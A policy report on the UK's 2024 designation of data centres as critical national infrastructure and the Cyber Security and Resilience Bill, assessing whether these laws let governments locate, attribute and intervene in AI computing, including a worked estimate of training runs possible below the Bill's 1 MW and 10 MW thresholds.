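# Data centres as critical infrastructure in the UK, Australia and allied states, and what this means for oversight of AI computing

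## What critical-infrastructure status means and what oversight of AI computing would need

A data centre is a building, or part of one, that houses computers and the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them running. Email, card payments, hospital records and the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models depend on data centres. Several governments now class them as critical infrastructure, a category that has long included power stations, waterworks and telephone networks. The UK calls this category critical national infrastructure (CNI) and defines it as assets whose loss would badly harm essential services, national security or the working of the state. It added data centres in September 2024. Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea have taken other legal routes, including registers, licences, disaster-related duties and checks on foreign buyers.

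The same data centres supply compute, meaning the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and the chips and facilities behind it. These laws may therefore be useful to anyone who wants governments to oversee AI development, though no legislature wrote them for that purpose. How useful they would be depends on whom they bind and what a government would need to know.

### Owner, operator, cloud provider, customer

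In Slough, the town west of London that has Europe's largest cluster of data centres, a property fund may own the land and shell of a data centre. An operator runs the site, which includes buying the electricity, cooling the halls, guarding the doors and renting out space. One tenant may be a cloud provider that fills a hall with its own servers and rents out computing power remotely. An AI developer then trains a model through an account with that provider. Each company contracts with the next and perhaps with nobody else in the chain, so the property fund has no particular reason to know that the AI developer exists.

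One company often fills several of these roles. Amazon and Microsoft have their own data centres in the UK. More commonly, a specialist firm builds the data centre and rents out space to tenants that include the big technology companies, according to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Clark, 2025). The latest edition (Clark, 2026) puts the UK's total capacity at about 2 gigawatts. Electrical power is the usual measure of size because it limits how much equipment a site can hold. The most useful measure is rated IT load, the power in megawatts that a data centre can supply to its computing equipment, excluding cooling.

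The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is in charge of the sector. Its 2023 public consultation, *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure*, distinguishes the main arrangements. These differences matter for AI because they determine who knows what the machines are doing.

| Arrangement | Who runs power, cooling and security | Who owns the machines | Who is placed to know the workload |
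|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation data centre | The operator | The customer | The customer |
| Co-hosting | The operator | The operator | The customer; the operator knows whom it bills |
| Cloud service | The cloud provider, or an operator whose space it rents | Usually the cloud provider | The customer; the cloud provider knows the account and the chips in use |
| Enterprise data centre | The organisation itself | The organisation itself | The organisation itself |

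Since one building can host all of these, DSIT proposed to regulate services rather than types of building. A provider might be responsible only for the room or the rack, or also for the servers and the software that divides them among users.

Infrastructure laws usually bind the operator. DSIT's 2023 proposal covered companies that offer colocation or co-hosting to others. Cloud providers above a certain size already had duties under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (NIS Regulations), the UK's cyber security rules for essential services. Neither covers a landlord who only owns the building or a customer who only runs a workload, though other laws may. The trade association techUK objected in its response that responsibility for some of the risks lay with customers or network operators. The problem goes further for AI than techUK argued, because the company with the legal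 duty can measure electricity use, but the company that knows what the workload is can be one or two contracts removed from it.

DSIT also proposed to leave out enterprise data centres, which an organisation owns and runs only for its own business. Their failure hurts fewer outsiders, and other rules already apply to many of the businesses that own them. That is sensible if the worry is an outage. But an AI developer that trains models in its own building, on its own chips, would run exactly such a data centre. (The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill of 2025, which followed, does bring in the larger ones.)

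### Three legal tools

Designation with security duties is the tool closest to the everyday sense of "critical infrastructure". A statute defines a class of companies or assets and requires them to protect themselves. In the UK, for example, a company that runs a public phone network must guard it against security compromises, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company that fails to. The EU applies similar duties to data centres through its NIS 2 Directive. SCL's *Data centres*, a legal overview, lists risk assessments, incident reports and accountability for executives, with penalties of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The UK's 2024 designation had no statute behind it, so it does much less.

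The state can use registration and licensing to find out who operates in an industry. Nobody may supply electricity to homes in Great Britain without a licence or an exemption, and Ofgem, the energy regulator, can enforce the licence's conditions. A register is weaker because it gives the state information but no permission that it can withdraw. British data centres did not have even a register when Clark wrote in August 2025. There was no duty to register, no formal definition of a data centre and no industrial classification code, and the commonly cited figure of 450 sites was techUK's estimate.

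The third tool is screening ownership changes. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSI Act), the UK government can review, condition or block acquisitions. In 2022 ministers used it to examine the telecoms group Altice's increase in its BT stake from 12% to 18%, and let the purchase stand. Screening applies at the time of a deal. A company that builds on its own land with its own money may give officials nothing to review, and a buyer who has clearance can take on a new tenant the next day unless the clearance came with conditions. Governments can combine screening with other tools. Slaughter and May's *A global gold standard* notes that DSIT considered making registered operators report any ownership change that would count as a trigger event under the NSI Act.

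All three tools address a particular set of risks. DSIT's consultation lists cyberattacks, physical attacks, insiders, equipment failure and extreme weather. A UK government factsheet cites the failure of two data centres serving one National Health Service trust during a heatwave in July 2022, and notes that ten operators take 80% of the industry's revenue. Ownership screening also addresses the risk of a hostile buyer. The consultation mentions AI as a source of demand, which operators were fitting more computing power into each rack to meet.

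Nothing on that list covers a data centre that works as its customer intends and produces a dangerous model. Infrastructure law and AI policy also have different tests of a site's importance. A one-day outage harms patients if it takes a hospital's records offline, whereas a one-day halt to a training run mostly harms the developer, so a site that only trains models could rank low as infrastructure but high as a concern for AI policy. Legislators passed these laws to guard against outages, cyberattacks and hostile ownership, and reading them as a basis for AI oversight is an interpretation. It carries some legal risk, because British courts can quash a minister's decision to use a statutory power for a purpose the statute was not meant to serve.

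### The case for governing AI through compute

The interpretation is tempting because of an argument unrelated to outages. The standard source for that argument is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper credits T. Hwang with raising the idea in 2018, but later work builds on the 2024 version.

They start from what goes into an AI model. Data and algorithms are files and ideas, which people can copy at almost no cost and which are very hard to control once public. Chips are objects. From this Sastry and colleagues draw four properties:

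- Compute is detectable. Training at the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place, and the sites can cover several football fields and draw tens of megawatts.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another.
- It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and each type has a measurable speed.
- Few suppliers make it. In early 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands produces, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

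On this argument, governments could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, to steer computing power towards some projects rather than others, and to enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues also explain why rules on harmful uses would not be enough. Training an advanced model takes many chips, but the finished model can run on relatively few, and a thief can copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to machines that nobody is watching. The nineteen authors disagreed about which mechanisms would be desirable, and they warned of threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and a concentration of power in whoever controls the chips.

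They also noted that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability, and this weakness has since grown the most. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats it as the most widely discussed structural threat to the whole approach, and adds that developers can distil a large model into a smaller one, or fine-tune an existing model with typically less than 1% of the compute used in its original training. *Beyond Training* (2026) covers inference, the running of a finished model. Developers can get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer or try many times, which sometimes takes about as much compute as a small training run. The paper finds that recent work still supports limits on training compute as a first filter, but not as the only control.

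Figures from Anthropic now support the sceptics. On 4 December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had suggested 10^26 as a starting point for regulation when it backed California's AI safety law, SB 53. Since June it has recommended 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

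Compute still matters, though. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, for the research group Epoch AI) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Spending on that scale pays for chips and buildings whether or not it goes into one enormous training run. But the size of a single run has become a weaker guide to the danger of the resulting model. Infrastructure laws apply to sites and companies, so they depend less on that link than a training threshold does. However, a smaller run fits into a smaller building, which may fall below the size at which a law applies.

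Developers are also discussing measures that cannot be observed by inspecting a data centre. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before its later training, as a basis for agreed limits on AI development. Inspectors could not work out a model's loss from the power supply or the chip count, so they would have to get it from the developer.

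### The four questions

Sastry and colleagues remark that knowing where AI chips are and who owns them reveals only so much about their use, because most AI development happens on rented machines. A government would therefore have to find out about use separately. Computing power is also excludable, meaning that users can be denied access to it, so a government could act on what it learns. This gives four questions to ask of any infrastructure law: under it, does the government learn where large computing facilities are, who controls them, and who uses them and for what, and can it step in? Steering compute towards favoured projects is left out because it is a matter for subsidies and export controls. The technical literature divides the problem similarly. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of military dependence on private computing, lists verifying chip location, verifying workloads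 and enforcing limits on use among the open problems.

**Where are the facilities?** A full answer would be a register of every site above a stated size, listing its address, its rated IT load and the number and type of its AI chips, updated as chips arrive. The chip details matter because most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, and power alone does not distinguish a bank's servers from an AI cluster. The nearest precedent is President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required US companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of large clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

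**Who controls them?** The register would have to name the owner of the building, the operator, the cloud provider and the owner of the chips, with the ultimate parent company of each and its home country. The home country matters because the United States and China both compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States and found American operators in 18% of them, or 48% by investment value. The estimate is rough because it rests on public reports up to 2024 and uses investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. It also counts a company as an operator if it either ran the site or sold cloud services, which merges two of the parties in the Slough warehouse. It may be more useful to know that Richardson and colleagues could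 identify no operator for 53% of the projects. A ministry that relied on press coverage would do no better, which is a fair argument for compulsory disclosure.

**Who uses the computing power, and for what?** This is the hardest question to answer by inspecting a building. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what a complete record might contain. An AI company would log the type of work, user, type of chip and chip-hours for each job, so that auditors could tell research on new models from service to customers. Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, and estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a similar but voluntary scheme, in which developers publish how they divide their compute. Both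 schemes rely on the developer's own records. A government that wanted a second source would have to turn to the cloud provider, the intermediary discussed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), perhaps through a know-your-customer duty to identify its clients. A colocation operator could add little beyond the tenant's name and power draw.

**Can the government step in?** Powers to demand documents, inspect a site or order a security fix are common in infrastructure law, but they are not enough. An official would also need the power to order a named operator or cloud provider to halt or restrict a particular workload quickly, on grounds set out in the statute and with a right of appeal. Whoever has the chips can easily unplug them, but stopping only one workload is harder. An operator that cuts power to a shared hall also cuts off the hospital or bank in the next row of racks, and a regulator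 with a duty to keep services running would see that as the harm it exists to prevent. The company might also refuse. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* considers that case for armed forces, where a provider the state relies on to enforce limits can turn down a disputed command, and the state may be unable to do without the same provider's machines.

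## The UK's 2024 designation of data centres as critical national infrastructure

On 12 September 2024 Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, announced that the government now classed data centres as critical national infrastructure. They were the first sector added to the category since space and defence in 2015. The status covers both the buildings and the cloud companies that operate from them. The UK government's press release that day, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, gives Microsoft, Amazon and Google as examples of these companies.

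Kyle promised data centre operators help but imposed no rules on them. A team of senior officials would watch for threats, give operators priority access to security agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and coordinate the emergency services after an incident. If attackers hit a data centre that held NHS patient records, the government would ensure there were contingency plans to protect appointments and operations. Clark adds that CNI sites are exempt from the planned power cuts that grid operators would impose if demand threatened to exceed supply.

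Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection and telecoms, gave Parliament the administrative details in a written statement, DSIT's *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024). DSIT would be responsible for data centres as a sub-sector of Communications, within structures that the Cabinet Office already ran. One stated aim was to improve the government's "visibility" of the industry. *Value of data centres to UK economy highlighted by government action*, a commentary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, counts fourteen CNI sectors by treating data centres as a separate sector, which is not the official classification.

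### How designation works

Under the official test, an asset is critical national infrastructure if its loss or compromise could severely affect essential services, or have a significant impact on national security, defence or the functioning of the state. Planning minister Matthew Pennycook repeated the test to MPs in November 2025 (Hansard, *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, 2025). The test has no threshold for size or power, so someone in government has to judge whether an asset qualifies.

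The Cabinet Office told a Commons committee in November 2023 that each sector's lead department identifies the most critical parts of the sector and sets priorities accordingly, then answers a structured set of questions from the Cabinet Office about the sector's security. The NCSC advises on cyber security, and the National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises on physical security. Owners and operators remain responsible for managing their own risks and paying for protection.

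CNI designation has no statutory basis. Where CNI companies have legal duties, these come from separate laws, such as the NIS Regulations for energy suppliers or the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 for phone networks. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in the same evidence that some private CNI operators fell outside cyber regulation and that the government wanted to bring them in so that it had the "necessary levers", which suggests that designation alone does not provide them.

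Data centres were unregulated in this sense when they joined the category. Clark found that designation does not itself add requirements, and the law firm CMS, in its note *Data Centres officially designated as “Critical National Infrastructure”*, also expected no immediate legislative change. The day after the announcement, operators still did not have to register, report outages to DSIT or disclose their customers, and ministers had gained no power to inspect sites or give operators orders.

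The government has not published a list of designated data centres, probably because it would help attackers. Before 2024, it had designated some sites holding sensitive data case by case. The 2024 announcement applies to the whole sector, but according to the Cabinet Office, DSIT would still identify its most critical parts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how officials rank a particular data centre, or whether their ranking includes sites that only train AI models.

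### The consultations and the outages

The designation was the easiest part of a longer plan. In its 2020 National Data Strategy, the government promised a stronger framework for managing risks to data infrastructure, and in 2022 it asked for views on what those risks were. Its security agencies also audited a sample of data centres whose operators had consented, and found generally high standards, with gaps and inconsistencies between sites.

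DSIT used these findings in its December 2023 consultation to argue that the market would not fix the problem. A colocation operator may protect its site only as well as its customers demand. It may decline to spend money on preventing more severe events because it treats them as *force majeure*, events for which its contracts excuse it. Each operator can act sensibly while nobody prepares for a heatwave or an attack that disables several sites at once. DSIT estimated the industry's losses from outages in the low single-digit billions of pounds a year, and customers' lost productivity at about £0.7 billion in 2019.

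The consultation's main proposal was a statute with a register, baseline security measures, incident reporting and a regulator to enforce them. DSIT listed CNI designation among the voluntary measures that would accompany the statute. It also warned that without a legal basis for gathering information, the government had limited ability to support operators or manage risks across sectors. The consultation closed in February 2024, Labour won the general election in July, and the new government made the designation in September. The statutory part came only with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill of November 2025.

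Kyle justified the decision partly by citing the CrowdStrike incident of summer 2024, which disrupted appointment and prescription records at 60% of general practices. McCarron's *Data centres given Critical National Infrastructure status in UK*, a law firm's commentary, also cites that year's ransomware attack on the pathology company Synnovis, after which London hospitals cancelled operations. Neither incident is a good example of a data centre failing, though both caused serious harm. CrowdStrike had distributed a faulty software update, which would crash computers regardless of a building's physical security, and the Synnovis attackers hit one supplier's services. The two data centre failures at an NHS trust during the July 2022 heatwave are much better examples.

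There are no outage statistics specific to the UK, so Clark uses a 2023 worldwide survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry think tank. In that survey, 60% of operators reported an outage in the previous three years, and about 14% of those had a serious or severe impact. Clark cautions that British sites may do better, since the survey includes countries with less reliable electricity.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya welcomed the new status but doubted that it would stop attacks. Its *Data centres as critical national infrastructure* (2024) describes the change as codifying what most people already assumed about the importance of data centres. The firm called the government's claim of protection against cyberattacks "somewhat optimistic".

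### Planning, grid connections and the Covenant

Ministers have meanwhile been trying to get many more data centres built. Clark reports a government estimate that the UK will need around 6 GW of capacity by 2030, up from about 2 GW now. The Treasury gives the figure as 6 GW of *AI* data centre capacity, which would imply a larger total. An official estimate for 2024 put colocation capacity in Great Britain at 1.6 GW, about two-thirds of it in London.

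Developers have asked for far more than 6 GW. In June 2026 a witness told the UK Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee that about 140 data centres had requested grid connections totalling 50 GW. That slightly exceeds the whole country's demand on the year's peak winter day. Much of the requested capacity will presumably never be built, which is one reason the government now wants developers to back their connection requests with credible commitments.

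Ministers had begun to remove planning obstacles to data centres before the designation. Soon after the 2024 election, Angela Rayner, then the housing secretary, took over two applications for very large data centres on green belt land, where planning policy restricts building. The local authorities had blocked both, but the government later approved them, citing demand for capacity and the risk that investors would go elsewhere in Europe. Under national policy for England, councils must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres.

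The clearest use of the CNI designation came in November 2025, when Pennycook cited it at the start of his case to MPs for letting data centres opt in to the regime for nationally significant infrastructure projects (NSIPs). Normally the local council decides a planning application. Under the NSIP regime, a developer asks the Secretary of State to take over the decision, and the Secretary of State may agree only if the project is nationally significant. An examining authority then hears from residents, the council submits a report on local impacts, and the Secretary of State makes the final decision. techUK's *Government Statement published on Recognising Data Centres as Nationally Significant Infrastructure* presents the reform as the government accepting the trade association's own request.

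Gareth Bacon, for the Conservative opposition, supported the aim but objected that the regulations did not define a data centre or set a minimum size. He also objected that MPs had to consider the regulations before seeing the national policy statement that would guide decisions. Pennycook replied that the statement was still in development. The government has since published a draft with decision-making criteria.

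AI Growth Zones are a separate programme with the same aim. The government has designated five areas that can support data centres of over 500 MW, where developers get faster grid connections and cheaper electricity. One such site could draw a quarter as much power as all the UK's existing data centres combined. POST's *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, a briefing from Parliament's science office, puts the planned investment at £28.2 billion.

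The newest measure is the Data Centre Covenant, which the Treasury published alongside the Budget on 28 October 2026. The government calls it a "clear offer" of faster delivery in return for responsible development (Woollacott 2026, *Data Centre Covenant*). HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets tests on energy bills, local investment, the environment, jobs and security. The tests are voluntary, but "strategic" data centres must meet them to get extra government help, including reserved grid connections. The Treasury has not yet defined "strategic", and lawyers cited in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* think uncertainty over the conditions could complicate developers' decisions.

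The security test goes further than the 2024 designation. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), operators should provide secure computing power for the NHS and other public services, work with the NCSC, share relevant information with the government and join exercises on prioritising essential services. There is no stated penalty for refusing, but a developer facing years in the queue for electricity has a strong incentive to agree. Ministers could in principle ask for the number of AI chips or the names of major tenants as part of the bargain, though they have announced no plan to do so.

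### Resilience or building permission?

The government's own presentation gives some support to the suspicion that the label mainly serves developers. Kyle announced it together with a proposed £3.75 billion data centre in Hertfordshire, and called the investment a vote of confidence. The developer, DC01UK, had just submitted its plans to the local council, and the project had approval by January 2025. *Planning Data Centres in the UK*, a guide for developers by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the label's language is useful to them because decision-makers must weigh local concerns against clear statements of national need when a project meets opposition.

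Environmental campaigners make a broader version of the complaint about the Covenant. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland said the UK was "rolling out the red carpet" while other countries cracked down on data centres' energy use (Alexander, 2026, *'Completely lacking in teeth'*). The government replied that it expected operators to use clean power except in extremely limited circumstances.

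However, the label has limited legal effect on planning. Rayner took over the green belt cases before the designation. A project does not need CNI status to enter the NSIP regime as a business or commercial development, since the list that data centres joined already included conference centres and tourism. Pennycook needed new regulations to add data centres, but he could have made the economic case for doing so without mentioning CNI. Ministers and developers have used the label as an additional argument.

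The resilience case also rests on more than a wish to build. A Conservative government did the groundwork, and its consultation dealt mainly with attacks and equipment failures. Priority access to the NCSC could matter a great deal in the first hours of an attack. More data centres outside London would give customers somewhere to move their work if the London sites failed. But the Treasury's argument has moved some way from protecting existing data centres. It now wants domestic capacity in case computing power becomes scarce worldwide, which is a reason to build more data centres even if every existing one is secure.

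The government has published no evidence that its CNI team has prevented or shortened an outage. The team may have done so, because successful prevention is hard to see and security officials rarely publicise it. But the public record since 2024 contains much more about building data centres than about making them resilient.

### What the designation tells the government

The designation alone does not require anyone to tell the government where a data centre is. DSIT's team may know the largest sites well through voluntary contact, but official statistics remain poor. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, reports that no official data sources on data centres are regularly updated, apart from a narrow series on operational sites that the energy department featured in June 2026. DSIT estimated in 2023 that the UK had at least 250 colocation sites. For all data centres, techUK gives a figure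 of 450 and Mishcon de Reya about 500. When the BBC mapped planned data centres in 2025, it used figures from a construction intelligence company.

The designation also does not address who controls data centres. Under the 2024 arrangements, operators need not disclose their owners or report a sale, even though DSIT's 2023 list of risks included ownership or influence by people who wished the UK harm. The NSI Act provides separate checks on acquisitions.

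The designation also gives the government no automatic information about who uses the computers or for what. Because it includes cloud providers, it puts officials in contact with companies that know who their customers are, but those companies have no duty to share that information.

Officials can help by sending advice from the NCSC, coordinating the emergency services and asking an operator to cooperate, but they cannot use CNI status to compel an operator to disconnect a customer or halt a training run. The exemption from planned power cuts instead helps keep the machines running when electricity is short.

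## The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its duties for data centres

Ministers introduced the statutory part of the plan, the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (the Cyber Bill), on 12 November 2025. It would make data centres an essential service under the NIS Regulations, alongside energy, water, transport and health, and set the first minimum standards for their operators' cyber security and resilience. As of 6 December 2026, it was not yet law. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' own amendments on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

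The government set out the bill's main choices on data centres in an April 2025 policy statement, which proposed to cover sites of 1 MW and above, or 10 MW and above for enterprise sites (Morgan Lewis, *New UK Cybersecurity Measures for Data Centers and Managed Service Providers*, 2025). In the same statement, the government put the colocation industry at 224 sites and 68 operators. DSIT's 2023 estimate had been higher for sites, so officials may still have been unsure how many companies they would regulate.

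The UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill impact assessment* lists data centres as one of three additions, alongside managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT, and large load controllers, which remotely adjust the electricity use of appliances such as car chargers.

### Which data centres the Bill covers

As introduced, the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) defines a data centre service as the provision of a physical structure that has an area for housing, connecting and operating IT equipment and that provides supporting infrastructure. Supporting infrastructure means at least one of electricity supply, environmental control, security and resilience. A structure can be a building, part of a building or a group of buildings, so a data centre can be one hall in a shared warehouse or a whole campus.

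Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* interprets the definition as excluding smaller server rooms and premises that weren't purpose-built as data centres. A property fund that lets an empty shell provides no supporting infrastructure, so it should also fall outside the definition. A landlord that also supplies power might fall within it, because providing one kind of supporting infrastructure is enough.

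The threshold for a service offered to others is a rated IT load of 1 MW. The Bill defines rated IT load as the maximum power available for the IT equipment, so a half-empty colocation site counts at its full capacity. The government's factsheet instead describes it as the supply to installed equipment in normal operation. An enterprise site with 12 MW available and 8 MW in use would therefore be in scope under the Bill's wording but might appear out of scope under the factsheet's.

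The 10 MW threshold applies to enterprise data centres, which an organisation owns or manages solely to provide IT services for its own business. An AI developer's own training site qualifies. This is less clear if the same machines also answer paying customers' queries, because a lawyer could describe that as either the developer's own business or an IT service for outsiders. If the developer rents space from a specialist firm that runs the building, that firm must comply from 1 MW because it is serving another organisation.

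The Bill can also cover data centres below the size threshold. It extends to them a power in regulation 8(3) of the existing NIS Regulations, which lets a regulator designate a smaller operator if an incident there would probably cause significant disruption to the service. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed a more explicit version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would have let Ofcom bring in a data centre of any size if an incident there would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life, judged partly by its customers and its links to essential services. That test is sensible for a small site that hosts hospital records, but it would do little to bring in a site that only trains models, which may have no customers.

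The Bill applies to foreign companies that provide data centre services in the UK, and they must nominate a UK representative. It also applies to the Crown, so a government department with a large enough data centre has the same duties as a private operator. The Bill exempts MI5, MI6 and GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency), as well as commercial services to the government that handle "secret" or "top secret" material. The exemption for commercial services covers only the classified part of the service, so hosting one secret system does not exempt a whole site.

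### What operators would have to do

The Bill as introduced would have made Ofcom and the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology joint regulators of data centres. On 5 February 2026, the Commons committee examining the Bill passed a government amendment that made Ofcom the sole regulator. The minister argued that a single regulator would reduce the administrative burden and strengthen accountability (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). Some official papers still describe the joint arrangement.

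Ministers keep separate powers under the Bill, though the department has apparently changed. Hansard's *Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026* (2026), a debate from September, lists Baroness Lloyd of Effra as a minister in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which seems to have taken over at least some of DSIT's work.

An operator above the threshold becomes an "operator of an essential service" automatically, without waiting for Ofcom to select it. It then has three months to notify Ofcom and supply:

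- its name;
- the address of its registered or principal office;
- the names of its directors or partners;
- up-to-date contact details.

It must report any change within seven days. Kanishka Narayan, the minister in charge of the Bill in the Commons, said in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026) that regulators needed these details to monitor the sector and its resilience.

The central security duty requires operators to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the network and information systems their service relies on, and to prevent incidents or limit their effects. Ministers can add detail through regulations and a code of practice. Ofcom would check compliance by requesting documents, interviewing staff, entering premises and inspecting equipment.

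The Bill tightens the deadlines for incident reporting. After becoming aware of a significant incident, an operator must send Ofcom an initial notice with brief details within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. It must copy both to the NCSC, which acts as the national cyber incident response team. The full report covers the incident's nature, timing and impact, including any impact abroad.

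Data centres must also report near misses, meaning incidents that "could have had" a significant impact. A backup cooling system that failed for an hour on a cool day might qualify, depending on what ministers later define as significant. The reporting test for other essential services has no equivalent wording, and Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative peer, proposed deleting it for data centres. There is a reasonable case for keeping it. Two data centres used by an NHS trust failed in the 2022 heatwave, and they may have had earlier warnings that other operators could have learned from.

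A training run that goes to plan is not an incident under the Bill, whatever the resulting model can do. The theft of a model's weights might be one, if the thieves got in through the operator's systems or the theft had some other significant impact in the UK. But in a colocation data centre the stolen files would be on the customer's machines, so the operator might never learn of the theft.

After submitting the full report, the operator must take reasonable steps to identify the UK customers the incident is likely to harm, and tell them what happened and why it thinks they are at risk. Operators therefore need usable records of their customers, but the duty does not require them to give those records to Ofcom or to notify customers based abroad.

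The Bill sets two maximum penalties, each a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The limit is £10 million or 2% for failing to notify Ofcom or supply the basic details, and £17 million or 4% for breaking the security duties, failing to report an incident, failing to warn customers or ignoring a formal request for information. A company with £1 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to £20 million for failing to notify Ofcom, and up to £40 million for ignoring a formal request for information. Regulations could later raise the limit to as much as 10% of turnover, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology*, a paper for the Lords committee that examines ministers' law-making powers.

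Ofcom could also charge operators periodic fees to cover the cost of supervising them, and could base the fees on turnover.

### Training runs on 1 MW and 10 MW

To see what the thresholds mean for AI, we need to convert megawatts into chips, and then chips into training time. The time a training run takes is the number of operations it needs divided by the product of the number of chips, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the software achieves in practice (utilisation).

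The first case uses Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The chip draws about 0.7 kW, or roughly 1.4 kW including its share of the server's other processors, memory, fans and networking. Its peak speed is about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation, which is typical for a large run, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

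A 10 MW site can then power about 7,100 chips, which together perform about 2.9 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, 10^25 operations take 3.5 million seconds, or 41 days.

The second case uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were in wide use in 2026. It assumes that each chip draws 2 kW, including all its supporting equipment, that its peak speed is 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the same arithmetic, and that utilisation is again 40%.

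| | H100-class chips | Blackwell-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on a 1 MW site | about 710 | 500 |
| Time for 10^25 operations | 405 days | 231 days |
| Time for 10^26 operations | 11 years | 6.3 years |
| Chips on a 10 MW site | about 7,100 | 5,000 |
| Time for 10^25 operations | 41 days | 23 days |
| Time for 10^26 operations | 405 days | 231 days |

These estimates rest on assumptions that could each be wrong by a fair margin. At 30% utilisation, the 231 days in the last row would become 309. Using 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on these chips, would cut the 231 days to about 116 if utilisation did not fall. Newer chips would reduce every figure in the right-hand column.

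If an AI developer built its own data centre with a rated IT load of 9.9 MW and filled it with 4,950 Blackwell-class chips, it could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in just over three weeks. Anthropic now recommends that regulation start at that threshold. A run of 10^26 operations, more than most of this year's Claude models needed, would take under eight months. A company with methods comparable to Anthropic's could therefore do the final training of a frontier model at this site without having any duties under the Bill, including a duty to tell Ofcom that the site exists.

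This gap is real, but leading developers have little reason to use it because they want results in weeks, need much more computing power for experiments and for serving customers, and already build on a larger scale. One of the government's 500 MW AI Growth Zones could hold around 250,000 such chips, which in theory would finish the same 10^26 run in under five days. The gap matters more for a smaller company with good algorithms, or for anyone who starts from an existing model. Fine-tuning a model trained with 10^26 operations would typically take at most 10^24 operations, which a 1 MW site could perform in 23 days.

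A developer could also split the work between sites, because the threshold applies to each data centre separately. A group of structures can count as one data centre, but two 9.9 MW sites in different towns probably would not, so neither would be subject to the duties.

The electricity network company and the local council would still have files on such a site, because with cooling it would need a grid connection of perhaps 12 MW, and a new building would need planning permission. But neither would have any reason to ask what the computers were for.

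### Ofcom's list and who may see it

The Bill would give the UK its first compulsory list of data centre operators, but not a register of large computing sites. An operator with twelve data centres would supply one office address. On the government's 2025 figures, the list would have at most 68 entries for the colocation industry's 224 sites. It would not automatically include the sites' locations, how much power they had, which chips they contained or who rented them. Directors' names would help somewhat to show who controls an operator, but operators would not have to name their shareholders or ultimate parent company.

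Ofcom could find out much more by issuing information notices, which it can send to any operator it regulates and to anyone else who seems likely to have the information it needs, including companies abroad. A notice can require the recipient to generate information or start collecting it. Ofcom can also publish a request addressed to a whole category of companies. One stated purpose of these powers is to establish who falls within the law, so Ofcom could lawfully ask every large business with its own data centre to state its rated IT load. That would reveal the 9.9 MW cluster, although Ofcom could do little with the information.

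Ofcom can only request information that it reasonably requires for its functions under the NIS Regulations. Power capacity easily meets that test, as do site addresses, which inspectors need in order to visit. The number of AI chips might meet it, for example if dense racks made a cooling failure more likely. Ofcom would find it much harder to justify asking which models a tenant was training on network security grounds.

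According to the government's factsheet, later regulations may add categories to the basic list. Adding categories is probably the simplest way to turn the list into a proper site register, and it would not need another Act.

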